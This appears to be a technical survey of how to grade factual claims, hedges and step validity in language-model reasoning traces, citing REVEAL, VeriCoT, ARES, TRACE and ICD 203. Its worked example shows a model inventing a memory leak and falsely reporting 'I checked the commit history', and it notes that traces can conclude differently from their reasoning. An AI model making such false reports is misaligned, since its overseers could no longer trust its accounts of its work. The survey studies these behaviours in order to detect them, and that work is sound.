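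The same test applies to "if". In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it also carries 0.42 bits, and extracting B alone raises this to 1 bit. Everyday "if" usually means more than the logical version, but it still doesn't assert B. This two-valued scheme can't represent "probably", though the principle still applies, since "v2.3 caused the errors" commits the writer to more than "v2.3 probably caused the errors".

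Published methods do not always stay within these limits. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) prompts the model to split a sentence by removing both "and" and "or" and rewriting it as smaller sentences where needed. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. The result gets perfect scores for splitting and for keeping names and times, but it omits that the crash caused the outage, which is what the reader of a diagnosis cares about most. The *CREDENCE* checker flags any adverbial clause as a reason to split, and "if" clauses are adverbial, so conditional sentences could be split too.

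The safest fix is to keep the marker in the claim and also record it separately. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) has separate fields for hedges and for the speaker's level of confidence. For reasoning text, each record could hold the original sentence, the extracted claim, any hedge or condition, and the earlier sentences it is presented as following from. Sentence 3 would then keep its "probably", and its "so" would be recorded as a link to sentences 1 and 2. Extractors can also use Metropolitansky and Larson's test for missing context, keeping any word whose removal would change the verdict.

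### Which sentences make claims

Even people who know the field need practice at deciding whether a sentence makes a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark sentences that contained a checkable factual claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after they had discussed their disagreements. Dividing reasoning text also requires rules for several kinds of sentence that are rare in finished answers.

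A question doesn't make a claim, but it may assume one. "Why does v2.3 leak memory?" assumes that v2.3 leaks memory, whereas "Could v2.3 be responsible?" leaves open whether it is. The grader should extract any assumed claim and grade it like any other, but not count it again if it repeats an earlier claim.

A plan is not a claim about what has happened. "I'll check the commit history" is not false if the model never checks it, though a grader may want to note the unfinished plan. "I checked the commit history" is a claim because it reports a past action. Similarly, a recommendation is not a claim, but any reason given for it is.

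A supposition does not assert its content, so sentence 6 gets no label. Any claim the model derives from a supposition is conditional on it. If the model continued, "Then memory use would grow with traffic," the claim to grade would be that memory use would grow with traffic *if* the leak were in the cache. An engineer can judge that without knowing whether there is a leak. If the model later writes "Since the leak is in the cache", it is asserting what it had only supposed, and the grader should label the claim at that point.

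Some suppositions exist only to be refuted. A model might write:

> Assume v2.3 did not cause the errors. Then they would have continued after the rollback. They did not, so v2.3 caused them.

The opening assumption is not an error, even though the model believes it is false. The middle sentence is a conditional claim, and it is the weak point here because a different cause could have ended at about the same time. The conclusion no longer depends on the assumption, so the grader judges it as an unconditional claim. Given the log, the conclusion is likely at best, but it is stated without hedging, so it is an unmarked inference.

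A statement that the model later withdraws ("wait, that is wrong") still counts as a claim. The grader should label it as originally written and note where the model withdrew it. A withdrawal covers only what it clearly refers to. For example, if the model withdraws its claim about a memory leak, it has not withdrawn "I checked the commit history", which is a separate false report. If it is unclear what "that" refers to, the grader should treat the earlier claims as not withdrawn.

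### Working notes or assertions

Researchers disagree about whether withdrawn claims should count against a model. On one view, exploratory text is working notes, and the model asserts only the claims it hasn't withdrawn by the end. People also try wrong ideas on the way to right ones, and mathematicians aren't marked down for lines they cross out. Atmakuru and Goyal give the example of a trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, withdraws the claim and ends with the correct answer. They accept that such a trace is arguably factual as a whole, and warn that penalising every false statement might suppress the exploration that makes reasoning effective.

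On the other view, graders should grade the text as written, because people and programs use it before the model reaches its conclusion. An engineer may stop reading at sentence 5. Many systems also pass one model's intermediate text to another step, and Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *VeriTrail* that each step is another chance for errors to arise and spread. Training is another reason to grade the text as written, because models in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments learned retracted false facts almost as readily as unretracted ones.

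A withdrawn claim that still affects the answer is a hard case for both views. Suppose the worked example continued like this:

> 8\. Wait, nothing in the log points to a memory leak.
>
> Answer: v2.3 caused the errors. Double the servers' memory before you deploy it again.

A grader who counts only the claims that the model doesn't retract will ignore sentence 4. The grader won't count the advice about memory either, because it is a recommendation rather than a claim, and so will find nothing invented. But the engineer is about to buy memory to deal with a leak, even though the model has already retracted its claim that there is one.

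A grader who marks everything as written will correctly label sentence 4 a false factual claim, but the sentence would get the same label if the answer had left out the advice and the withdrawal had worked. The label alone does not distinguish a harmless false start from one that costs money.

The note on the withdrawal lets the grader tell these cases apart. After labelling sentence 4 and noting its withdrawal in sentence 8, the grader checks whether anything later still depends on that sentence. Here the advice depends on sentence 4, because the text gives no other reason for more memory, so sentence 4 should count as if it had never been withdrawn.

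Grading claims as written is the better default, provided that withdrawn claims are reported separately. Someone assessing the model's final position can then leave out withdrawn claims that no later step relies on, and someone choosing training data can count them all. If the grader records only surviving claims, the person choosing training data has to start again from the original text.

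## Grading a chain of steps

Later steps in a chain of reasoning rest on earlier ones, which makes them harder to grade than separate claims. Suppose the worked example had continued after sentence 4, "v2.3 has a memory leak", with this:

> So its memory use will grow the longer it runs.

The new sentence is a good inference, because a leak makes memory use grow. But the log contains no evidence of a leak, so it gives no reason to believe the new sentence either. A grader with only one label must either fail a sound inference or pass an unsupported claim.

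A step therefore needs two checks, one for whether the evidence supports the facts it brings in and one for whether its conclusion follows from the earlier steps if those are taken as true, which is its conditional validity. Lee and Hockenmaier call these properties groundedness and validity, and give the example of a step that says Einstein died in 1965. If the question states that he died in 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is invalid. The distinction helps whoever has to fix the model tell whether it misread a source or drew a bad conclusion.

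### The REVEAL protocol

REVEAL, a benchmark from 2024, sets out both checks in detail. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built it to test verifiers, which are programs that judge whether a chain is correct. They took questions on general knowledge, sport and rough numerical estimates, and had three models answer them one sentence at a time. The main set has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps. Annotators make up to four decisions about each step:

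1. *Relevance.* Does the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step does not count against the chain.
2. *Type.* Does the step bring in outside knowledge (an attribution step), draw a conclusion from earlier steps (a logic step), or do both?
3. *Attribution.* If the step brings in outside knowledge, does a Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or leave it unsupported? The annotator reads up to three paragraphs, and stops at one that fully supports or contradicts the step.
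4. *Logic.* If the step draws a conclusion, does it follow from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that every outside fact in them is true?

That last assumption keeps the two checks separate. In one of the paper's examples, a chain lists populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and ends with the conclusion that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, so that step fails on attribution, but the conclusion passes on logic because it follows from the two figures.

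For a mixed step, the annotator judges the logic as if the facts were true, and the facts as if the inferences were correct. For example, a model might write "The rollback came at 14:30, so v2.3 was live for 28 minutes" when the log gives the rollback time as 14:20. The annotator records only an attribution fault, because 14:30 is 28 minutes after the deployment and the logic therefore passes. If the model had written "The rollback came at 14:20, so v2.3 was live for 28 minutes", the time would be right but the subtraction wrong, and the annotator would record only a logic fault.

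REVEAL leaves the logic of steps after a faulty logic step undefined. Suppose the chain about Texas had concluded from the same figures that California has more people, then given California as the answer. The answer follows from the sentence just before it but conflicts with the two figures. The annotator cannot take all the earlier steps as true, because they contradict each other. A false fact usually doesn't cause this problem, because the annotator can pretend it is true.

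Jacovi and colleagues gave annotators the attribution and logic checks as separate tasks. Checking attribution requires close reading of one paragraph, while checking logic requires following the whole argument, and they found that each can interfere with the other. Five people from a pool of 13 labelled nearly every item and wrote a reason for each label.

### Where REVEAL's annotators disagreed

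Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, even after three pilot rounds. The researchers moved 224 further answers, 18% of the total, into a separate set because each had at least one step with no label that at least three of the five annotators agreed on. They then read the disputed steps and categorized the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per step.

| Cause of disagreement | Attribution steps (199) | Logic steps (52) |
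|---|---|---|
| General world knowledge | 26% | 15% |
| Unclear definitions of the labels | 24% | – |
| Specialist knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| Missing hedges | 13% | – |
| Unclear references | 13% | 31% |
| Calculations or units | – | 42% |
| An invalid inference in an earlier step | 1% | 29% |
| Dispute over relevance | – | 23% |

Better instructions could remove some of this. The researchers suggest clearer guidance on when to use world knowledge and on where one attribution label ends and the next begins. The 29% for invalid earlier inferences is a reason for caution about the "undefined" rule, because annotators can apply it only if they agree that an earlier step was faulty.

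In the main set, 87.5% of logic steps were correct, but the paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of attribution steps. Another 38.6% were unsupported. The researchers checked 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 19 were not factual and 21 were true, so reading "unsupported" as "false" would have been wrong about half the time. Of the true steps, 13 had relevant paragraphs that did not settle the matter without further knowledge or reasoning, and six had irrelevant paragraphs. One step combined two claims, only one of which had support, and one used a surname that the search had matched to the wrong subject.

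### Step decisions and whole-chain verdicts

Jacovi and colleagues then ran verifiers on the main set. The table gives their macro-F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of items given a label that should have it, with recall, the share of items that should have the label that were given it. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. These models are all several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest.

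| Verifier | Attribution, two labels | Attribution, three labels | Logic | Chain, single verdict | Chain, from step decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 | – | – |

Every verifier did worse at judging logic than at attribution, which meant deciding whether a paragraph supported a step. The language models tended to call nearly every inference correct. The T5 classifier, trained on simple factual entailment, was the best at attribution and the worst at logic. But when attribution also required telling contradicted steps from unsupported ones, four of the five verifiers scored lower on it than on logic, so whether logic is harder depends on how many labels attribution has.

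The last two columns compare two ways of judging a whole chain. In one, the model reads the full chain and gives a single verdict. In the other, it labels each step, and a program fails the chain if any step is faulty. Labelling each step worked better for all four models, mostly because single verdicts passed faulty chains. A chain is correct only if every step is, and a model that reads it all at once can miss a faulty step because the chain seems plausible overall. Labelling makes the model check every step.

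The comparison favoured a strict method, since about 80% of the chains were faulty. Grading by step also rejects more correct chains as they get longer. If a verifier wrongly faults 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a flawless ten-step chain 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a flawless fifty-step chain only 8% of the time. For long traces, it is better to report which steps failed than to combine the step decisions into one verdict.

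### Finding the premises of a step

REVEAL's annotators judge a step against everything before it. This is manageable with three or four steps, but in a long trace most earlier text is irrelevant to the step and can distract the grader. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) have a model list each step's premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A model then checks the step's logic against those premises alone.

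A missing premise does more harm than an extra one, because the grader can no longer verify the step. In tests, the larger models found around 90% or more of the premises in mathematics problems. Asking about all the earlier steps at once worked better than asking about one pair of steps at a time. The pairwise method took far more queries and led models to list indirect premises as well.

Mukherjee and colleagues separate *native errors*, where the step itself is wrong, from *accumulation errors*, where the step is sound but at least one of its premises is not. The table shows the percentage of steps labelled correctly in chains that reached a wrong answer on grade-school problems.

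| Model and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The big gain is in the last column, and it comes partly from a change of method. When the model saw all the earlier steps, it had to spot inherited faults itself, whereas once the premises are identified, a program follows the links and marks every sound step that rests on a faulty one. This also produces more false alarms on correct steps. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels, and the researchers found five mistakes when they checked 71 of its error labels. They also found that errors inserted on purpose were easier to detect than errors models had made themselves, so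 tests built on planted errors probably overstate how well the verifier detects errors.

A step often needs a premise that the text doesn't state. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) has a model translate each step into formal logic, and a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can be true together) checks whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the documents or common sense, and the solver checks again. A step can fail as contradictory, ungrounded (the model finds no suitable premise) or untranslatable.

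Their example asks whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

1. The chain restates Charlie's birth year and home, and the question supplies both.
2. It says that he is at most 18. The method adds a common-sense premise: a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.
3. It says that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. The document gives the limit as under 21, which is broader, so the step follows.
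4. It concludes that Charlie qualifies, which needs no new premise.

A grader who looked for the number 18 in the document would have wrongly failed step 3. Feng and colleagues add that if step 2 had said "at most 15", the method would report a contradiction. But the premises as written would only leave "at most 15" unproved, because they set an upper limit on Charlie's age and no lower one. Graders can easily confuse "contradicted" with "unsupported" in the same way.

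Making a premise explicit gives graders a specific claim to judge. Read as a claim about the errors, "The rollback fixed it" follows from the log only if nothing else that could have ended the errors changed between 14:20 and 14:24. Two graders who disagree about the sentence may find it easier to decide whether an engineer would accept that premise.

The method accepts few chains. It passed 15.2% of them on questions about tax law, 25.3% on biomedical questions, and 45.2% on a set of logic puzzles. Answers were more often correct when the chain had passed. In tax law, 87.0% of the answers with passing chains were correct, compared with 80.0% of all answers. On the puzzles the figures were 94.1% and 75.8%, and on biomedical questions the difference was only about three points. A pass is therefore mild to strong evidence that the answer is correct, depending on the subject, but a failure is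 only weak evidence that it is wrong. A chain that passes can still contain errors, because the solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the premises the model supplied, and the model can get either the translation or the premises wrong.

### Three rules for inherited error

A rubric must say what happens to good inferences from a bad premise. Suppose the user of the worked example adds that the team aims to roll back within 30 minutes of a rise in errors, and asks whether it did. The model writes:

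> A. The error rate rose at 14:05.
>
> B. The rollback came at 14:50.
>
> C. So the rollback came 45 minutes after the rise.
>
> D. That is more than 30 minutes, so the team missed its target.

The log records the rollback at 14:20, so the team took 15 minutes and met its target. Step B is a misreading of the log, and steps C and D follow correctly from B.

| Step | Take earlier steps as true | Pass faults on | Stop at the first error |
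|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pass | Inherited error | Not graded |
| D | Pass | Inherited error | Not graded |
| Result | 3 of 4 pass | 1 of 4 passes | First error at B |

Taking earlier steps as true measures the model's reasoning most fairly, because the model made only one mistake. But the resulting score of 75% would mislead a manager who wants to know whether to believe D. Passing faults on gives the manager the right warning, but makes one mistake look like three. Stopping at the first error shows an engineer what to repair, but leaves the rest of the chain unexamined, including any steps that don't depend on the error. If the model had added "The deployment finished at 14:02", a grader who stops at B would never confirm it, but a grader who passes faults on along the premise links would.

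A claim with an inherited error has lost its support, but it may still be true. If the rollback had actually happened at 14:40, C would be wrong about the 45 minutes, but the team would still have missed its target, so D would be true.

The most useful record lists each step's premises and gives the step two verdicts, one on its facts and one on its logic. A program can then compute the result under any of the three rules without anyone grading the chain again.

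You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, pass on doubts as well as definite faults. Their method, ARES, goes through the chain many times. At each step, a model estimates the probability that the claims kept so far entail the next one, and the program keeps that claim with the same probability. A step's score is its average over all the runs, which estimates

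τₖ = Σ_α Pr(α) · E(claims kept in α, step *k*)

where α is one possible selection of earlier claims and *E* is the model's estimate. Suppose B gets 0.1 because the log contradicts it, and C gets 0.9 when B has been kept and 0 when it hasn't. C then scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09.

The method needs at least ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²) runs to bring the scores of all *m* steps within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ. For four steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 254 runs. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so more runs won't correct poor estimates of entailment by the model.

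On very long synthetic chains, ARES reached an F1 of 90.3%, 27.6 points above the next best method. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors, it did about as well as a plain judge that read the whole chain, scoring 0.640 to the judge's 0.643 with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. Leaving out doubtful premises seems to help mainly when errors carry through many later steps.

### Locating the first error

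In many benchmarks, a verifier must give the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if there is none. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) applies this test to arithmetic programs, mathematical derivations and medical reasoning, and warns that a failure may become visible only after the step that caused it. In the chain above, an engineer who remembers meeting the target will object to D, but the error started at B.

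*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides recent scores. The researchers collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and planted no errors in them. They define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it doesn't count as an error, but a false claim made along the way does.

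This definition also does not count an unsupported but plausible claim as an error, so sentence 4 of the worked example, about the memory leak, might well pass. A good score on such a benchmark does not show that a grader can catch invented facts.

Physicists labelled most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed which label. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 85.9% of the time. They agreed on which step contained the first error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% allowing a difference of one step.

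Eight models then graded the solutions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed, so chance is 0.5. Without the reference answer, the models averaged 0.637. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 0.844, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.795. On average, the models identified the exact first error in only 26.1% of the faulty solutions. With the reference answer in the prompt, balanced accuracy rose to 0.796 and the share of first errors identified rose to 37.9%. Some of the shortfall comes from debatable labels. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the language models and the final label all pointed to the same step, the models identified the first error 38.2% of the time without the reference answer and 63.2% with it.

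The reference answer helped mainly by showing which final answers were wrong. The share of solutions flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points among those with a wrong answer. Among the 24 solutions with a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, the share fell by 8.3 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so there was no sign of improvement. A program that only compared each answer with the reference answer would have reached a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

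Yeadon and colleagues then told the graders that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. The graders flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these faulty solutions than when they had the true reference answer, and 38.9 points fewer than when they had no reference. Wrong reference answers also occur in practice, since the published answer was wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they had reviewed closely. For grading steps, it is safer to withhold the reference answer, or at least to run the grader both with and without it.

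Of the 24 errors in reasoning that reached correct answers, only two undermined the argument for the answer. Eight were in explorations or were repaired later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect what the question asked. Lee and colleagues likewise found that most erroneous steps do not affect the conclusion. They suggest that step-level grading should trace each error through the steps that depend on it, which requires the premise links described above.

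### Scoring the shape of an argument

Another approach looks at the role each step plays and ignores its content. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) starts from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a person supports a claim with data and a warrant, the rule that connects the data to the claim. Its classifier gives each sentence one or more of eight labels. Six come from Toulmin: claim, data, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from psychological work on how people keep track of their own thinking.

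The score is

TRACE = 0.7 *V* + 0.3 *C*, with *C* = ½ × (1 + (good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions)

*V* measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over the text. For *C*, moving from data to a claim is a good transition, and moving from monitoring to a qualifier is a bad one because it suggests unresolved doubt. A text with ten transitions, five good and one bad, gets a *C* of 0.7.

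Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. This correlation is between averages, so it does not mean that the score can sort individual chains. Depending on the subject, chains with correct answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average than chains with wrong ones. When Kim and Yang used the score to predict which of two answers GPT-4.1 would prefer, it was right 64% of the time in mathematics and 50% in creative writing, which is no better than guessing.

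The classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.666 against labels from three researchers, whose agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.672. It did worst on warrants, the parts of an argument that determine whether the conclusion follows, with an F1 of 0.547.

Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score well. In the chain about the rollback, correcting 14:50 to 14:20 would not alter any sentence's role, so the score should hardly change. The score also penalises hedging. A plain claim gets full marks for *V* and a qualified claim gets half, so "v2.3 caused the errors" scores higher than "v2.3 probably caused the errors", even though the log supports only the hedged version. Adding TRACE to the reward raised a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 77.9% to 84.7%, but the same reward could teach a model to drop its hedges. TRACE may be useful for spotting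 muddled text quickly, but it cannot replace either check on a step.

### Testing whether the steps support the answer

A grader also needs to check whether the final answer follows from the steps before it, since a model can reason towards one conclusion and then state another. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, remove the answer from the trace and ask a grader which of the multiple-choice options the remaining text supports, or whether it is inconclusive. If the grader's choice differs from the model's answer, the trace is inconsistent. Removing the answer prevents the grader from reading the reasoning charitably to make it fit the answer.

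They applied the test to about 65,000 traces from six models in six languages, after translating the non-English ones into English. Depending on the model, between 0.9% and 3.1% of traces were inconsistent in English, and between 8.5% and 13.3% in Korean. The rates were higher when the model's answer was wrong, at 3.4% to 12.9% in English and 18.0% to 28.1% in Korean.

The low rates are hard to trust. Two human annotators agreed well on which answer a trace supported (kappa 0.70), but the automated grader matched their consensus on only 15 of 24 traces. Its mistakes alone could produce a rate of 1% to 3%, or hide a higher one. The difference between languages is more believable because it appears in all six models, though translation errors may explain part of it.

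In the extended worked example, the test would catch the advice to double the servers' memory, because that advice relies on a withdrawn claim. It would pass the chain about the rollback, because the steps support the answer that the team missed its target. To find the fault in that chain, a grader has to check step B against the log.

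## Telling whether an inference is marked

A step can pass both checks and still mislead readers if the model states a likely conclusion as a recorded fact. A grader therefore also needs rules for deciding whether the wording marks the conclusion as an inference.

### Marking devices

English has one set of words for how certain a writer is and another for where the information came from. Du, Wastl and colleagues use this distinction to sort expressions of belief in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026). In reasoning text, a grader will mostly meet four devices:

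| Device | Examples | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "probably", "might", "it is possible that" | How certain the claim is |
| Source words | "the log suggests", "judging by the timing" | What evidence the claim rests on |
| Connective | "so", "therefore", "which means" | That the claim follows from earlier ones |
| Stated assumption | "assuming nothing else changed" | What else has to be true |

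When a sentence attributes an inference to a source, the grader should also check what it claims about the source. "The log suggests a memory leak" is worded as an inference, but if nothing in the log points to a leak, the grader should fail the claim about the log. "The log shows" and "the commit history confirms" don't mark an inference, because they present the content as something the source establishes.

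"Must" marks a sentence as an inference but also expresses near certainty, so a marked inference can still be overconfident. For example, "v2.3 must have caused them" is clearly a conclusion, since nobody who had watched it happen would put it that way.

### Whether "so" is enough

Suppose the model had written "So v2.3 caused them", without "probably". The reader could see that this is a conclusion and go back to the premises, which is arguably enough to mark it, but "so" doesn't indicate that the conclusion might be wrong. The same word introduces arithmetic ("so the rollback came 15 minutes later"), where nothing is in doubt.

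The safer rule is to accept "so" alone only when the evidence entails the conclusion. If the conclusion is only likely and "so" is its only marker, the grader should label it an unmarked inference. Sentence 3 counts as marked because it contains "probably".

A stated assumption can mark an inference without a hedge such as "probably". From "Assuming nothing else changed after 14:20, the rollback ended the errors", an engineer can see what to check.

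### How far a hedge reaches

By default, a hedge covers only the claim in its own clause. In "v2.3 probably caused the errors, and it has a memory leak", the leak is a plain statement. It is easier to miss in this version:

> v2.3's memory leak probably caused the errors.

In "v2.3's memory leak probably caused the errors," the word "probably" applies to whether the leak caused the errors, and the leak's existence is assumed. Du and colleagues note that an assumption like this remains when a writer negates the sentence or turns it into a question, so graders can use either change as a test. "v2.3's memory leak did not cause the errors" still implies that there was a leak, so the hedge doesn't cover the leak's existence, and the grader should label that as a separate, unhedged claim.

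Writers also hedge once and then carry on as if the matter were settled:

> v2.3 may have a memory leak. The leak is in the cache.

When a sentence hedged with "may" is followed by one that continues the guess, a reader who remembers the "may" will apply it to both, but a reader who skims, or a program that extracts single sentences, will not. The grader should treat the second sentence as unhedged unless its own wording expresses doubt, as in "In that case, the leak would be in the cache." An introduction such as "One possible explanation is this:" can cover the whole paragraph or list it introduces. A general disclaimer such as "I may be wrong about some of this" doesn't mark any inference, because readers can't tell which claims it is about.

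The logic of "probably" supports this rule. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) includes a pattern in which the conclusion has to keep the "probably" from a premise: if a leak would make memory use grow, and v2.3 probably has a leak, then memory use will probably grow.

A conclusion that depends on two probable claims may need a weaker word than "probably", because the claims can be improbable together. If each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 49% if they are independent, and could be as low as 40% if they are not.

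### The precedent in intelligence analysis

The closest human precedent is a standard for US intelligence analysts, who also write conclusions for readers who often can't check the evidence. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, traces it to the 2004 law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the intelligence agencies. Congress passed the law after the September 11 attacks and the assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, replaced a 2007 version and contains nine standards for written analysis.

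The third standard in ICD 203 requires that a report "properly distinguishes between underlying intelligence information and analysts' assumptions and judgments". Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments are conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. In the worked example, the log entries are the underlying information, and "v2.3 probably caused them" is a judgment. "The rollback fixed it" is also a judgment, and it relies on the assumption that nothing else ended the errors. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and should explain what would follow if it were wrong. Sentence 7 doesn't state its assumption or explain what would follow if it were wrong.

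The second standard covers uncertainty. Analysts who express a likelihood must choose from two sets of terms with fixed ranges:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
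| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence, which is how far the analyst trusts the basis for the judgment, and bans stating both in the same sentence. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version didn't define the confidence levels, and analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. A rubric for reasoning text should therefore define its terms, including those such as "might" and "may" that aren't in either ICD 203 set. A workable definition is that a writer who uses these words claims only a real possibility, one that the evidence leaves open and that is worth considering.

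### Markers that are too strong or too weak

Once the terms are defined, the grader can record whether an inference has a marker and whether that marker fits the evidence. The table applies both checks to three sentences from the worked example.

| Sentence | Marker | Certainty expressed, compared with the log | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. "So v2.3 probably caused them." | "So" and "probably" | About right | Marked inference |
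| 4. "v2.3 has a memory leak." | None | Far too high | Falsely factual claim |
| 7. "The rollback fixed it." ("it" = the errors) | None | Too high | Unmarked inference |
| 7. "The rollback fixed it." ("it" = the leak) | None | Far too high | Falsely factual claim |

The "probably" in sentence 3 does not apply to sentence 4, even though a charitable reader might take the leak as an explanation of how v2.3 caused the errors. It also does not apply to sentence 7, which no longer expresses the earlier doubt. "The rollback probably ended the errors" would have been a marked inference.

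Adding a hedge to sentence 4 helps only if the hedge matches the evidence. "v2.3 might have a memory leak" is an open guess and is worded as one. "v2.3 probably has a memory leak" is also a guess, but "probably" means that a leak is more likely than not, and nothing in the log supports that. The grader should label the second version an open guess and note that the marker is too strong.

The same note belongs on "v2.3 almost certainly caused the errors". That sentence is still a marked inference, because readers can see that it is a conclusion. "The deployment may have finished at 14:02", by contrast, is too weak, because the log records the time. An engineer who trusts the "may" could waste time confirming it.

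Graders can't tell whether the log makes v2.3 75% or 85% likely, and Kamath and colleagues found that people's ratings vary most in the middle of the scale. It is sensible to note a mismatch only when the marker is at least two rows of the ICD 203 table away from what the evidence supports. For v2.3, "very likely" would then pass, but "almost certainly" would not.

### How consistently raters apply ICD 203

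ODNI grades reports against the standards using an unpublished rating scale. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it as a 26-page document with four levels for most standards: poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). The standard on accuracy has its own three levels. Two raters agree on a score and add comments, and a third checks their work. According to Bishop, the four-point scale was still in use in 2024.

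Tests of the scale usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how closely raters' scores for the same items match. A value of 1 is perfect, and researchers often call values under 0.40 poor and those from 0.60 to 0.74 good. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes two early experiments with a version that had eight of the nine standards. In the first, 41 postgraduate students read the scale for about half an hour, then rated reports on invented intelligence problems. Their ICC was 0.29. In the second, 36 other students first practised on a sample report in small groups, and the ICC was 0.61 for the ten reports that three people had rated. Practice probably helped, but the confidence intervals are very wide and both extend below zero.

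The same research group then ran a larger test in which 15 people rated 64 reports after two hours of training. The ICC was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. The single-rater ICCs for the individual standards were poor to fair.

van Gelder, a member of the group, sees grounds for "cautious optimism", since the official process also uses three people. But two of those people confer before they agree on a score, so the process may not gain as much as averaging three independent ratings. None of these tests used real intelligence reports, and all of them scored whole reports instead of single sentences. Judging the marking of one sentence may be easier, but the results are a good reason not to rely on one grader.

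Raters in the larger test also complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. Judging the third standard properly means working out what assumptions an analyst has made, which is hard. A tired rater may instead give more points for more signs that the analyst has separated facts from judgments, whether or not the separation is right. A grader of reasoning text could make the same mistake by counting hedges. Requiring the grader to write down which claim each hedge covers would make this mistake less likely.

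Editors at one US intelligence agency have come closer to grading by sentence. Bishop reports that they labelled individual edits with the standard each one served, but gives no figures on how consistently they did so. Marking inferences well doesn't guarantee good analysis. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compares tradecraft standards with two other tests, accuracy and whether the assessments made a difference to a decision maker, and concludes that none of the three is perfect.

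### How automated graders react to hedges

Automated graders may mark claims down for being hedged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with EMBER, a benchmark built on question answering and instruction following. Its outputs contain expressions of certainty or uncertainty that don't affect whether the output is correct, so they shouldn't affect the verdict. Most of the judges were biased against outputs with these expressions, especially expressions of uncertainty. Those judges are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

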